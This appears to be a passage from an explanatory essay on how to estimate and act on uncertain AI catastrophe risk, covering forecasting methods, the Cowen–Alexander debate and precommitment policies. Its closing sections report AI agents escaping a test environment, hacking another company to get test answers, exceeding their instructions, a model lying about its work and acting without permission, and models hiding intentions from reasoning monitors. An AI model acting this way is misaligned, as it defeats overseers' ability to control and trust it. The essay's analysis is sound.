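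Harford sees an advantage in the institute also asking the models about smaller disasters, because people can observe whether those happen, and they may reveal something about the larger ones. The human panel also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. If such events turn out to be much more or less common than forecast, that would be some evidence about how reliable the forecasters are, though their record on events that kill 50 people could be a poor guide to their forecasts of one that kills 800 million.

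Estimates also depend on who is asked. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 1,321 people who answered a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power gave a median probability of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range for a similar question put to the audience at a public event at Harvard. The gap may reflect the audience's choice to attend an event about the danger, but they also answered a slightly different question more than two years later. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a mean Metaculus forecast, as of March 2026, of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

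Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of selection inflates researchers' and forecasters' estimates too. People often go into AI because they believe it can change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Selection could also lower the estimates if people who think AI is too dangerous refuse to work on it. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be a reasonable rule for governments, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

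### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The study by Saeri and colleagues seems far more alarming than any of these panels. Experts in the study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

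The experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities and a 21.0% chance from weapons and cyberattacks if companies and governments carried on as usual. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%. Five risks remained above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the precautions short to avoid influencing the answers, so the experts did not agree on what "pragmatic" meant.

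Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the results as a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". But the study's threshold also covers losses above $100 billion and intangible harm, so an outcome could count as catastrophic even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when they found that some AI risks already caused more damage than that each year.

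Comparing the two panels shows how much these definitions may matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of any AI-driven event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2031. The Delphi experts gave almost as high a chance to catastrophe from a single category of risk, although their financial threshold was the same and their threshold for deaths was one million. They may have been thinking of damage that builds up gradually or can't be measured in money, or they may have been more worried.

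The panel's estimates may be biased. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, and only 163 of those people (20%) took part. Others nominated themselves or joined through colleagues. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Specialists may also worry most about their own subject. The panel consisted of experts on AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts.

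The published figures are also averages, which a few very high estimates can raise a lot. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 95%, the average is 10.4%. Similarly, the 2023 survey had a median of 5% but an average of 16.2%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one probability because the risks are probably correlated. If they were independent, a 10% chance of each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The researchers treat 10% as a convenient reference point and describe the figures as a summary of beliefs. The study is more useful for seeing which AI risks worry specialists most than for estimating how likely millions of deaths are.

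### In defence of numbers

Defenders of these forecasts reply that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing, only less precisely. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Using numbers can also make contradictions easier to spot. Suppose someone gives AI extinction a one-in-a-million chance and an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off the American power grid for a day a 1% chance. After such an attack, they would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times their original estimate, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The contradiction would have been harder to notice if they had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that the attack would worry them.

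Another argument is that changes in a forecast can be informative even if its exact level isn't. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasters can do well on an event that is unique in its details, but these forecasters knew of many earlier invasions and could watch troops gathering at the border.

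Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can give a probability to a unique event, but they object to using these estimates to justify policy because so little evidence supports them. Governments still have to make decisions when evidence is thin. For example, countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, yet governments must choose how much to spend on preventing another nuclear attack.

The most direct reply is to find reference classes after all. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several for the arrival of superhuman AI:

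- **Newly dominant species.** Humans drove many other species extinct. Depending on which animals one counts and how one adjusts for humans being exceptional, the share that disappears within 50 years ranges from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%.
- **Other proposed causes of extinction.** Asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks give an average of about 0.005% over 50 years.
- **Threatening inventions.** None has caused human extinction so far, which gives an average of about 4%.
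- **Faulty products.** Recalls of cars, medicines and meat give an average of 2.3% for serious defects.

The third estimate is above zero because a record without extinctions can't prove that extinction is impossible. Freitas-Groff uses a statistical rule that treats the record as if it contained one extra invention and half an extra extinction. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). If 81 past inventions seemed threatening, the estimate is 0.61%, and if only seven did, it is about 6%. These are close to Freitas-Groff's lowest and highest figures for this class. Another common rule, which adds two inventions and one extinction, would roughly double both estimates. The result therefore depends mostly on which inventions one considers threatening and which rule one picks.

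Freitas-Groff's classes support probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction from AI by 2070, and estimates from 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control. Freitas-Groff presents these figures as starting points to adjust in light of other arguments.

Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep offering examples that suit it. Someone worried about AI can point to the large animals that disappeared after humans arrived, and a sceptic can answer that those animals neither designed humans nor tested them first. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is useful, but the top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's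 complaint about reliability. The exercise also makes extreme estimates harder to defend, since most of the classes don't support a chance above 50%, and anyone who puts the risk at one in a million has to explain why nearly all of them are misleading.

### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives a 10% chance of catastrophe while the other gives 0.01%. The ordinary mean is

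(10% + 0.01%) ÷ 2 ≈ 5%.

The geometric mean multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root:

√(0.10 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

Strictly, one should do the same for the chance of no catastrophe and then scale both results to add up to 100%, but that only raises the answer from 0.32% to 0.33%. The ordinary mean is about 15 times as high.

Very low estimates affect the geometric mean much more than the ordinary mean. If the second forecaster lowered their estimate from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the ordinary mean would still be about 5%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.03%. If the second forecaster said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the first forecaster said.

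The ordinary mean is exactly right if one of the two estimates is correct and you have no idea which. For example, suppose one bag of marbles is 10% red and another is 0.01% red. If you toss a coin to choose a bag and then draw a marble, the chance that it is red is about 5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean and considers a case where two experts give 10% and 1%. The choice matters less there, because the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean is about 3.2%.

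The geometric mean makes more sense if the forecasters started with the same beliefs and then saw different evidence. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people predicting two tosses of a coin. Both give two heads and two tails a one-third chance each, and heads then tails and tails then heads a one-sixth chance each. One then sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Together, their evidence is enough to be certain of heads then tails. The geometric method gives that sequence a probability of 100%. The ordinary mean gives it only one third. It also gives one third to two heads, which the second person has ruled out, and one third to two tails, which the first person has ruled out.

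But this works because each person reports a probability for every possible sequence. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that the two people could more easily just say what they saw. If they had instead watched equally long runs of tosses and each reported only the chance of heads on the next toss, the ordinary mean would often be about right.

Tests on real forecasts offer some support for the geometric approach. When researchers combined the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, a geometric mean of the odds did better than an ordinary mean of the probabilities. But 69 questions are too few to show which method is better for events with a chance of one in 10,000.

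Freitas-Groff's figures show how much the choice of mean can matter for AI. For newly dominant species, the same data give a weighted ordinary mean of 6.7% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.5%.

For forecasts of AI catastrophe, the argument about separate evidence is fairly weak. The people in the 2022 tournament spent months sharing their evidence and still disagreed, so most of the disagreement probably came from how they interpreted it. That is closer to the case of the two bags, where at most one view of the world is right, so the ordinary mean is the better choice. But the result depends almost entirely on how much you trust the worried forecaster. A weight of 50% on the 10% estimate gives 5%, a weight of 20% gives 2%, and a weight of about 3% gives 0.3%, the same as the geometric mean.

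## Is deep uncertainty a reason to worry less or more?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worried and sceptical groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI differed by a factor of more than 150. Some people take a gap that wide as a sign that the danger is too speculative to dwell on. Others reply that the danger can't be ruled out if nobody knows how large it is. The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in 2023.

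### Cowen's radical agnosticism

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen says that most living Americans have known only an unusually calm stretch of history, with relative physical safety and no truly radical change in technology. He thinks AI will end this calm and that people will be bad at predicting what comes next, as they always have been. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea what printing would do, and the people who first burned fossil fuels had no better idea of what would follow. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen would still choose a world with the printing press.

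He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism". Every specific long-term future is unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone, so we shouldn't be impressed that it is about as likely as many other remote futures.

Cowen also explains why clever people might become too worried. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and also easier to describe. Anyone can picture an explosion, but describing how a society adapts to a new technology requires explaining how millions of people change their jobs, laws and habits in response to each other. He therefore expects people who reason about the future from a blank slate to become more pessimistic the longer they go on, whatever the real danger. The 2022 forecasting tournament, in which months of argument changed few minds, is a rough test of this. But its participants were arguing with opponents, whereas Cowen means people who talk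 themselves into a belief.

One objection is that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Cowen replies that people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, because the period of calm is ending anyway, and that AI at least offers large benefits, including help against other existential risks. He adds that if the United States waited, China might build it instead. This reply addresses people who want to stop AI altogether, but it has less force against those who want to check its safety first or develop it more slowly.

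Cowen's history is slightly oversimplified. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C, roughly twice today's central estimate. He understood the mechanism well but badly misjudged the speed, thinking coal would take centuries or longer to have such an effect. He also expected people in cold countries to enjoy the warming. But factories had been burning coal for about a century by 1896, so Cowen is right about the people who started the process.

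Cowen is also less agnostic than he tells others to be. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, and he thinks it might prolong American dominance. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of a radical technology, these are guesses too. He could answer that past technologies have mostly turned out well, but then he would be relying on a base rate rather than on agnosticism.

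### Alexander and the alien starship

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he thought people would probably survive, but he objected to using uncertainty as the reason to think so. He said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, and he tried three versions.

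Cowen might mean that hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so the base rate is very low and only strong evidence should move anyone away from it. Alexander asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and no earlier starships would supply a base rate, but few people would find that comforting. He accepts that one could count a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, none of which killed humanity, but says one could equally count about a dozen times that a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor. His second count is shaky, since *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived alongside each other in East Africa for almost half a million years. Even so, this is reference-class tennis again, and Cowen hadn't explained why his comparison was better.

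Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one outcome among many. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries, traders looking for uranium, or long dead. If someone lists 100 outcomes and the aliens kill everyone in one of them, the chance of extinction seems to be 1%. But they could halve that chance by adding 100 harmless outcomes to the list, without learning anything about the ship. The method assumes that every outcome on the list is equally likely, which nobody has shown.

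The last possibility is that Cowen treats the risk of any unproven danger as zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread that way either.

Cowen called an AI-caused catastrophe a distant possibility and favoured work on making AI follow human wishes. Alexander reasonably objects that "distant" could mean 1% or 33%.

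The starship example also has a weakness, because the worry comes from the ship rather than from the uncertainty. A ship that size is strong evidence of a civilisation far more powerful than ours, and the ship is on its way here. People are just as unsure about undetected aliens but don't worry about them. Alexander thinks AI resembles the ship because the technology exists and is heading towards abilities above our own, while Cowen thinks it resembles the printing press. Only evidence about AI can settle this disagreement, such as how its abilities are growing and whether its makers can control it.

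### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

Alexander says that if you have no information about whether "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a 50% chance, and that if you give any other number you must be relying on some evidence. Someone who applied this rule to extinction from AI would give it a 50% chance and be very worried.

The rule is a version of the principle of indifference, according to which possibilities are equally probable if you have no reason to favour any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and also showed how it goes wrong. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton explains Keynes's example of a book you have never seen. You know nothing about the colour of its cover, so you give "red" and "not red" a 50% chance each. By the same reasoning, you give black 50% and blue 50%. The cover can be at most one of these colours, but the chances of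 red, black and blue add up to 150%.

Someone who knew nothing about AI would have the same problem. They would give 50% each to AI killing everyone this century, humanity surviving and getting rich from AI, and AI changing very little, which adds up to 150%. They could fix the total by treating these as three equally likely outcomes, which makes extinction 33% likely. But they could also divide survival into 99 outcomes instead of two, and then extinction would be 1% likely. The answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Alexander made the same objection to counting stories about the starship.

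According to *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), a discussion on the forum The Motte, Alexander has answered that the rule covers only elementary statements, not those that combine several others. A commenter there asked how anyone could tell which statements are elementary without understanding the words. "AI kills everyone" is certainly not elementary. If it requires four independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 6%, but if any one of the four would be enough, its probability is about 94%.

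Dividing the possibilities as finely as possible doesn't fix the rule. We know that two tossed coins can land in four equally likely ways because we know how tossing works. Norton points out that if the two coins are in a collector's display case, they probably show one head and one tail, so that visitors can see both sides. Some quantities also have no smallest pieces. Norton's example is light, which we can describe by its wavelength or its frequency. Someone forecasting AI progress might know only that some stage will take between 1 and 10 years. The chance that it takes less than 2 years is 11% if every length of time is equally likely, but 56% if every speed is equally likely, from a tenth of the stage per year to the whole stage per year.

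Norton concludes that a probability can't represent total ignorance. He would give the same degree of support to every outcome that logic leaves open, so "red or black" gets no more than "red" alone. Multiplying that degree of support by a number of deaths would not give an expected loss. On this view, someone who knew nothing about AI could not justify Alexander's 50%, or Cowen's confidence that catastrophe is a distant possibility. Philosophers haven't settled the matter. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* argues that the indifference principle might still be valid, because nobody has proved whether it can be stated consistently.

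Alexander repeats the 50% rule in a later post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, but adds that people reject 50% for AI because they know a good deal about it. For example, most technologies don't destroy the world, though AI seems more likely to do so than a minor invention. He weighs such evidence and estimates a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2100. This is a better argument than the rule, and it brings him closer to Cowen, since both now start from the record of past technologies.

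Doubt about your own reasoning predictably pulls extreme estimates towards the middle, so it should make you worry more if you think the risk is tiny and less if you think catastrophe is almost certain. If your argument gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 5%, your overall estimate should be about 0.05%, which is 500 times higher. If your argument gives 99%, but there is a 20% chance that it is wrong and the risk is really 5%, your estimate should fall to about 80%.

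### Trial and error

Cowen's post is better read as advice about how to make decisions when nobody can see far ahead, though Alexander treats it mainly as an argument about how likely extinction is. Cowen writes that at some point a person's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" should take over. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can gather it all. The philosopher Karl Popper thought people learn by trying out ideas and discarding the ones that fail. Someone who agrees with them will distrust a long argument about an unfamiliar subject even if they can't find the mistake, because an argument can be improbable as a whole even if each step is likely, as in the Sable story. On this view, it would be safer to let many people try things, see what breaks and fix it.

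Aviation became safe partly through learning from accidents. Two Comet airliners broke up in mid-air in 1954, and investigators found that repeated changes in cabin pressure had weakened the metal. Engineers already knew about metal fatigue, but that knowledge alone hadn't prevented the crashes. After the investigation, manufacturers built stronger aircraft.

But the crashes left engineers alive to study the wreckage. Trial and error works when people survive their mistakes, notice them, and can learn about large mistakes from small ones. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Under a permanent dictatorship, people might understand the mistake but be unable to correct it. Cowen's method therefore suits AI if small failures come well before large ones, which Collier expects if AI improves gradually. The method would fail with an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough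 to overpower people, because people would have no small failures to learn from.

Decentralised decisions also have a drawback when a single mistake can be fatal. Suppose 20 companies each test a dangerous design, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. There is a 64% chance that at least one releases it. The others can learn from that error if the harm is small and reversible, but if the harm is global and permanent, one company's misjudgement has decided the outcome for everyone.

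### When uncertainty favours caution

Irreversible harm makes it more valuable to learn before acting. Imagine a technology that is worth 10 units to society if it is safe and does 100 units of permanent damage if it isn't. There is a 5% chance that it isn't. The expected value of launching it now is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

That is better than never launching it, which is worth nothing. But if tests costing 1 unit would reveal whether it is safe, the expected value of testing first is

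0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

If people could easily undo the damage, they could skip the tests and learn from the launch. If the tests would reveal nothing, running them would only waste 1 unit. The case for caution here depends on both permanent harm and a real chance of learning from the tests.

How much there is to learn depends on how much evidence a probability is based on. A commenter on The Motte compares two people who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, one after watching 100 flips and the other after watching none. If the next flip is tails, the first person's estimate barely moves, while the second person's should drop to 33% if they began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The two should bet the same way if they have to bet immediately, but the second has far more reason to wait if they can. Alexander argues that a probability doesn't have to convey how much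 someone knows, because anyone who cares can ask, and a government choosing between launching and testing has good reason to do so.

Caution also makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. People put up with smoke alarms that go off when they make toast, because a false alarm costs a minute and a missed fire can cost a life. A precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

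where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *r* is the share of that chance which the precaution removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the precaution. This can make an exact probability unnecessary. Take the sceptical and worried groups mentioned above, who put the risk at 0.12% and 20%. A precaution that halves the risk is worth up to 0.06% of the loss to the sceptics and up to 10% of it to the worried group. Both should accept one that costs 0.01% of the loss, and both should reject one that costs 15%. They need to settle their disagreement only for precautions in between.

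Finally, uncertainty raises the expected harm when harm grows faster than its cause. If each person with a new virus infects two others, the tenth round of infection contains 1,024 people. If there is instead an even chance that each person infects 1.5 or 2.5 others, the average is still two, but the expected size of the tenth round rises to about 4,800, because the higher rate adds far more infections than the lower rate removes.

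This effect reverses once harm reaches a ceiling. In a village of 1,000 people, the virus would infect almost everyone by the tenth round if each patient infected two others. If that rate were equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, the virus might infect only a small part of the village, so uncertainty would lower the expected harm. Extinction is also a ceiling, because deaths can't exceed the population. Someone who thinks a moderately capable AI would be harmless should therefore worry more on learning that AI might turn out much more capable than expected, while someone who thinks it would kill everyone should find uncertainty about its abilities reassuring, because the outcome could only be better than they expect.

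### When it doesn't

The people who spot the starship could fire nuclear missiles at it. This might help if the aliens were hostile, but it might start a war if they were peaceful. Uncertainty about the aliens is a good reason to watch the ship and try to talk to it, but it doesn't favour firing the missiles, because that precaution could itself cause a disaster.

Cowen raised a similar worry about AI policy in a podcast with the economist Russ Roberts, which he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). He argued that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of an uncertain danger. To enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, governments would need the power to monitor computing everywhere, and some government might keep that power for other purposes. If a ban cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% but added a 3% risk of permanent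 tyranny, it could easily do more harm than good. Those figures are invented, and nobody has better ones. But anyone who thinks a possible catastrophe is enough to justify a ban must also consider the catastrophes the ban could cause.

Precautions can also cause irreversible harm, including deaths, by blocking something useful. In 1999 the maker of the first rotavirus vaccine withdrew it in the United States after doctors linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 infants. Few American children died of rotavirus, so the decision made sense there. But the virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year in poor countries, which had to wait until at least 2006 for another vaccine.

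In *Regulating AI*, an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Bronwyn Howell says regulators don't know which harms from AI they are trying to prevent, so they may stop something beneficial. With medicines, by contrast, they have a good idea of the safe dose before a drug goes on sale. But they know the safe dose because companies had to run trials first, so the comparison supports testing AI as much as it supports restraint in regulating it.

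The other exception involves tiny probabilities of enormous harm. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill 10^20 people by magic if you refuse. If you think the threat has a one in 10^15 chance of being real, refusing has an expected loss of 100,000 lives, so you should apparently pay. If you still refuse, the stranger can threaten to kill even more people. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God.

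Almost everyone agrees that you should keep the $10, but philosophers disagree about why. One answer is that a threat becomes less believable as it grows, so the stranger gains nothing by making a bigger one. This works only if belief falls at least as fast as the threat rises. Another is to cap how bad any outcome can count as being, but it is hard to say where the cap should be. A third is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a driver who followed that rule on each trip would never wear a seat belt, because the chance of dying on a single short drive is well below that threshold.

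Most published estimates of AI risk are far too high for this problem to arise. Even the sceptical group's 0.12% is several times the 0.02% chance per century that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth, and governments pay astronomers to look for those. The problem arises when people multiply a very small change in the risk by the number of people who might ever live. If that number is 10^16, a research grant that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 10 million lives in expectation, which would make it better than almost any other use of the money. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even tell whether the grant lowers the risk or raises it.

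## When should preparation happen if the date is unknown?

Someone who takes the danger seriously may still want to wait for a clear sign before spending much on preparation. Waiting saves money if the danger never comes, and people who start later will know more about the AI they are dealing with. Waiting fails if the sign comes too late, or if people can't agree on what it means.

### The smoke-filled room

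Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people who wait for an agreed sign before preparing will start too late. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.

He drew on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let in smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as the room filled up. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups made up of three genuine participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

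A group of three ought to do better than one person. If each member had behaved like the students who were alone, the chance of at least one report would have been

1 − 0.25^3 ≈ 0.98, or 98%.

In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke entered a room where three people were filling out questionnaires. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, or 38%. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to panic over nothing, so each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. They all see calm faces and stay where they are.

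Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it. It does this even though it is poor evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false and smoke coming from under a door is a better sign. He expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but no shared signal that lets people act on them without fear of looking foolish.

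One of his reasons is that when a machine succeeds at a task, people also change their opinion of the task. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine could play chess well without being intelligent in general. Another reason is that researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard.

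At one conference, several famous researchers on a panel agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers: empty a dishwasher with a robot without breaking anything, and score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best Winograd score at the time was between 50% and 70%. Programs reached about 90% in 2019, around the end of the two years.

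The experiment supports Yudkowsky's argument less well than it seems to. When Latané and Darley interviewed the students afterwards, those who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. They may have said this to hide their embarrassment. But if they were telling the truth, the others' calm had changed what they believed, and better evidence could have changed it back without an alarm.

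Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasting, wrote a reply to Yudkowsky. According to the summary in *Beyond fire alarms*, she thinks people rarely wait for one decisive signal. Instead, evidence builds up, more people discuss it, and a few speak out early at the risk of embarrassment. She also notes that people often ignore real fire alarms. But she agrees that people tend to be less cautious about a danger when others can see them.

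### Warnings since 2017

Yudkowsky was right that milestones would pass without agreement that AGI was near. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists several achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at Go, passing for a human in conversation (the Turing test) and creating art. AI has now done all of these, and few people took any of them as the sign. Yudkowsky also predicted that sceptics would dismiss the danger by pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and experts still disagree about how close the danger is.

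People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In his Forethought essay, Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that it has. He would set the bar higher but considers the question debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from the valley and plan for it, but as they climb into it, the haze thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered.

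Grace's account fits other events better. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 made far more people pay attention to AI, and work on safety increased afterwards, even though the release proved nothing about when AGI would arrive. In 2026 one company also acted on warnings that were far less serious than a catastrophe.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment through a previously unknown bug. The agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of some of its latest models and put its largest planned training run on hold. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes a second pause in late September,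 after agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions.

Three days later, news broke that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a system does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission.

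These decisions show that a company can act on warning signs without waiting for a clear signal of danger. They are weaker evidence that companies would make a large sacrifice, because customers don't want a model that lies about its work, and OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* also describes it as rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety concerns.

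The warnings did not produce agreement either, and people who had seen the same incidents drew opposite conclusions, much as Yudkowsky predicted. In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, endorsed the idea. President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

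### Promising a response in advance

The students in the smoke-filled room might have done better if they had agreed beforehand to leave as soon as anyone saw smoke. Each could then have acted without first working out what the others thought. An if-then commitment applies this idea to AI by requiring certain protections to be in place if a model has a certain capability (Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, 2024). Karnofsky (2024) adds that the developer promises to delay the model if necessary.

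For example, a company could promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus until safeguards stop novices from getting this help. The company needs a test for the ability, a rule about how often to run the test, and someone with the authority to stop the release. Nobody has to forecast when a model will gain the ability, so people who expect it next year can agree to the same promise as people who expect it in 2045. Until then, the company has to spend money on little more than the testing.

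OpenAI has such a policy, called the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026 the company said that preliminary evidence suggested its Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools, and kept several kinds of training and testing on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI acted before it was sure that the model had reached that level, which is sensible if acting late is much worse than acting early.

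A commitment removes the need to forecast a date, but someone still has to estimate how fast AI is improving. Suppose the danger begins when AI can do tasks that take an expert 1,000 hours, and the safeguards take a year to build. At the recent pace of about tenfold growth a year, work on the safeguards has to start when AI can do 100-hour tasks. If progress then becomes twice as fast, the safeguards will be six months late.

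People also disagree about where to put the threshold and whether a model has crossed it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what a cautious person might have promised in 2020, such as pausing AI development if a model deceived people or pretended to share its makers' goals. Models have now done these things, or come close, and the industry as a whole has not paused. It may be true that nobody made that promise, and that researchers have since learned that some deceptive behaviour is less dangerous than it sounded, but a company could say the same about any threshold once it becomes inconvenient. A commitment is therefore more credible if someone outside the company decides whether the condition has been met.

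Tests can also miss the danger. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and OpenAI officials have conceded that it is unclear how well one of their main safeguards works. They read the reasoning that a model writes down as it plans, but the model may leave out its intention to break a rule. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had often run several tests at once and that employees struggled to keep up with the data. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a promise to act on the results would have come too late to prevent it. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release, so a commitment that covers only releases would not apply to them.

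Competition makes any promise harder to keep. Reuters reports that OpenAI greatly sped up its vetting of new models in recent years as competition grew. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A rival that doesn't monitor its models avoids that expense, and a long pause would cost a company much more than monitoring does.

A treaty could bind all the rivals. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes one that would take effect if AI systems reached agreed danger levels, with the countries that signed it checking on each other. One objection is that countries would race to those levels and hope they could stop there. They could set the levels lower, but then they would have to stop sooner, on weaker evidence, and would be more tempted to break the treaty.

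### Two mistakes about uncertainty

Ord warns against using the uncertainty about dates to justify picking whichever date one likes, as long as some experts find it credible. The mayor in his volcano example does this, and Ord expects many government ministers to reason the same way about AI. Worried people can make the same mistake by treating the earliest credible date as settled.

The second mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay used a 20-sided die to explain the problem. If you roll it until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 rolls. After 50 rolls without a 1, you should still expect to need 20 more, and this is true even just before the roll that comes up 1. Someone who waited for the expected number to fall before preparing would never prepare.

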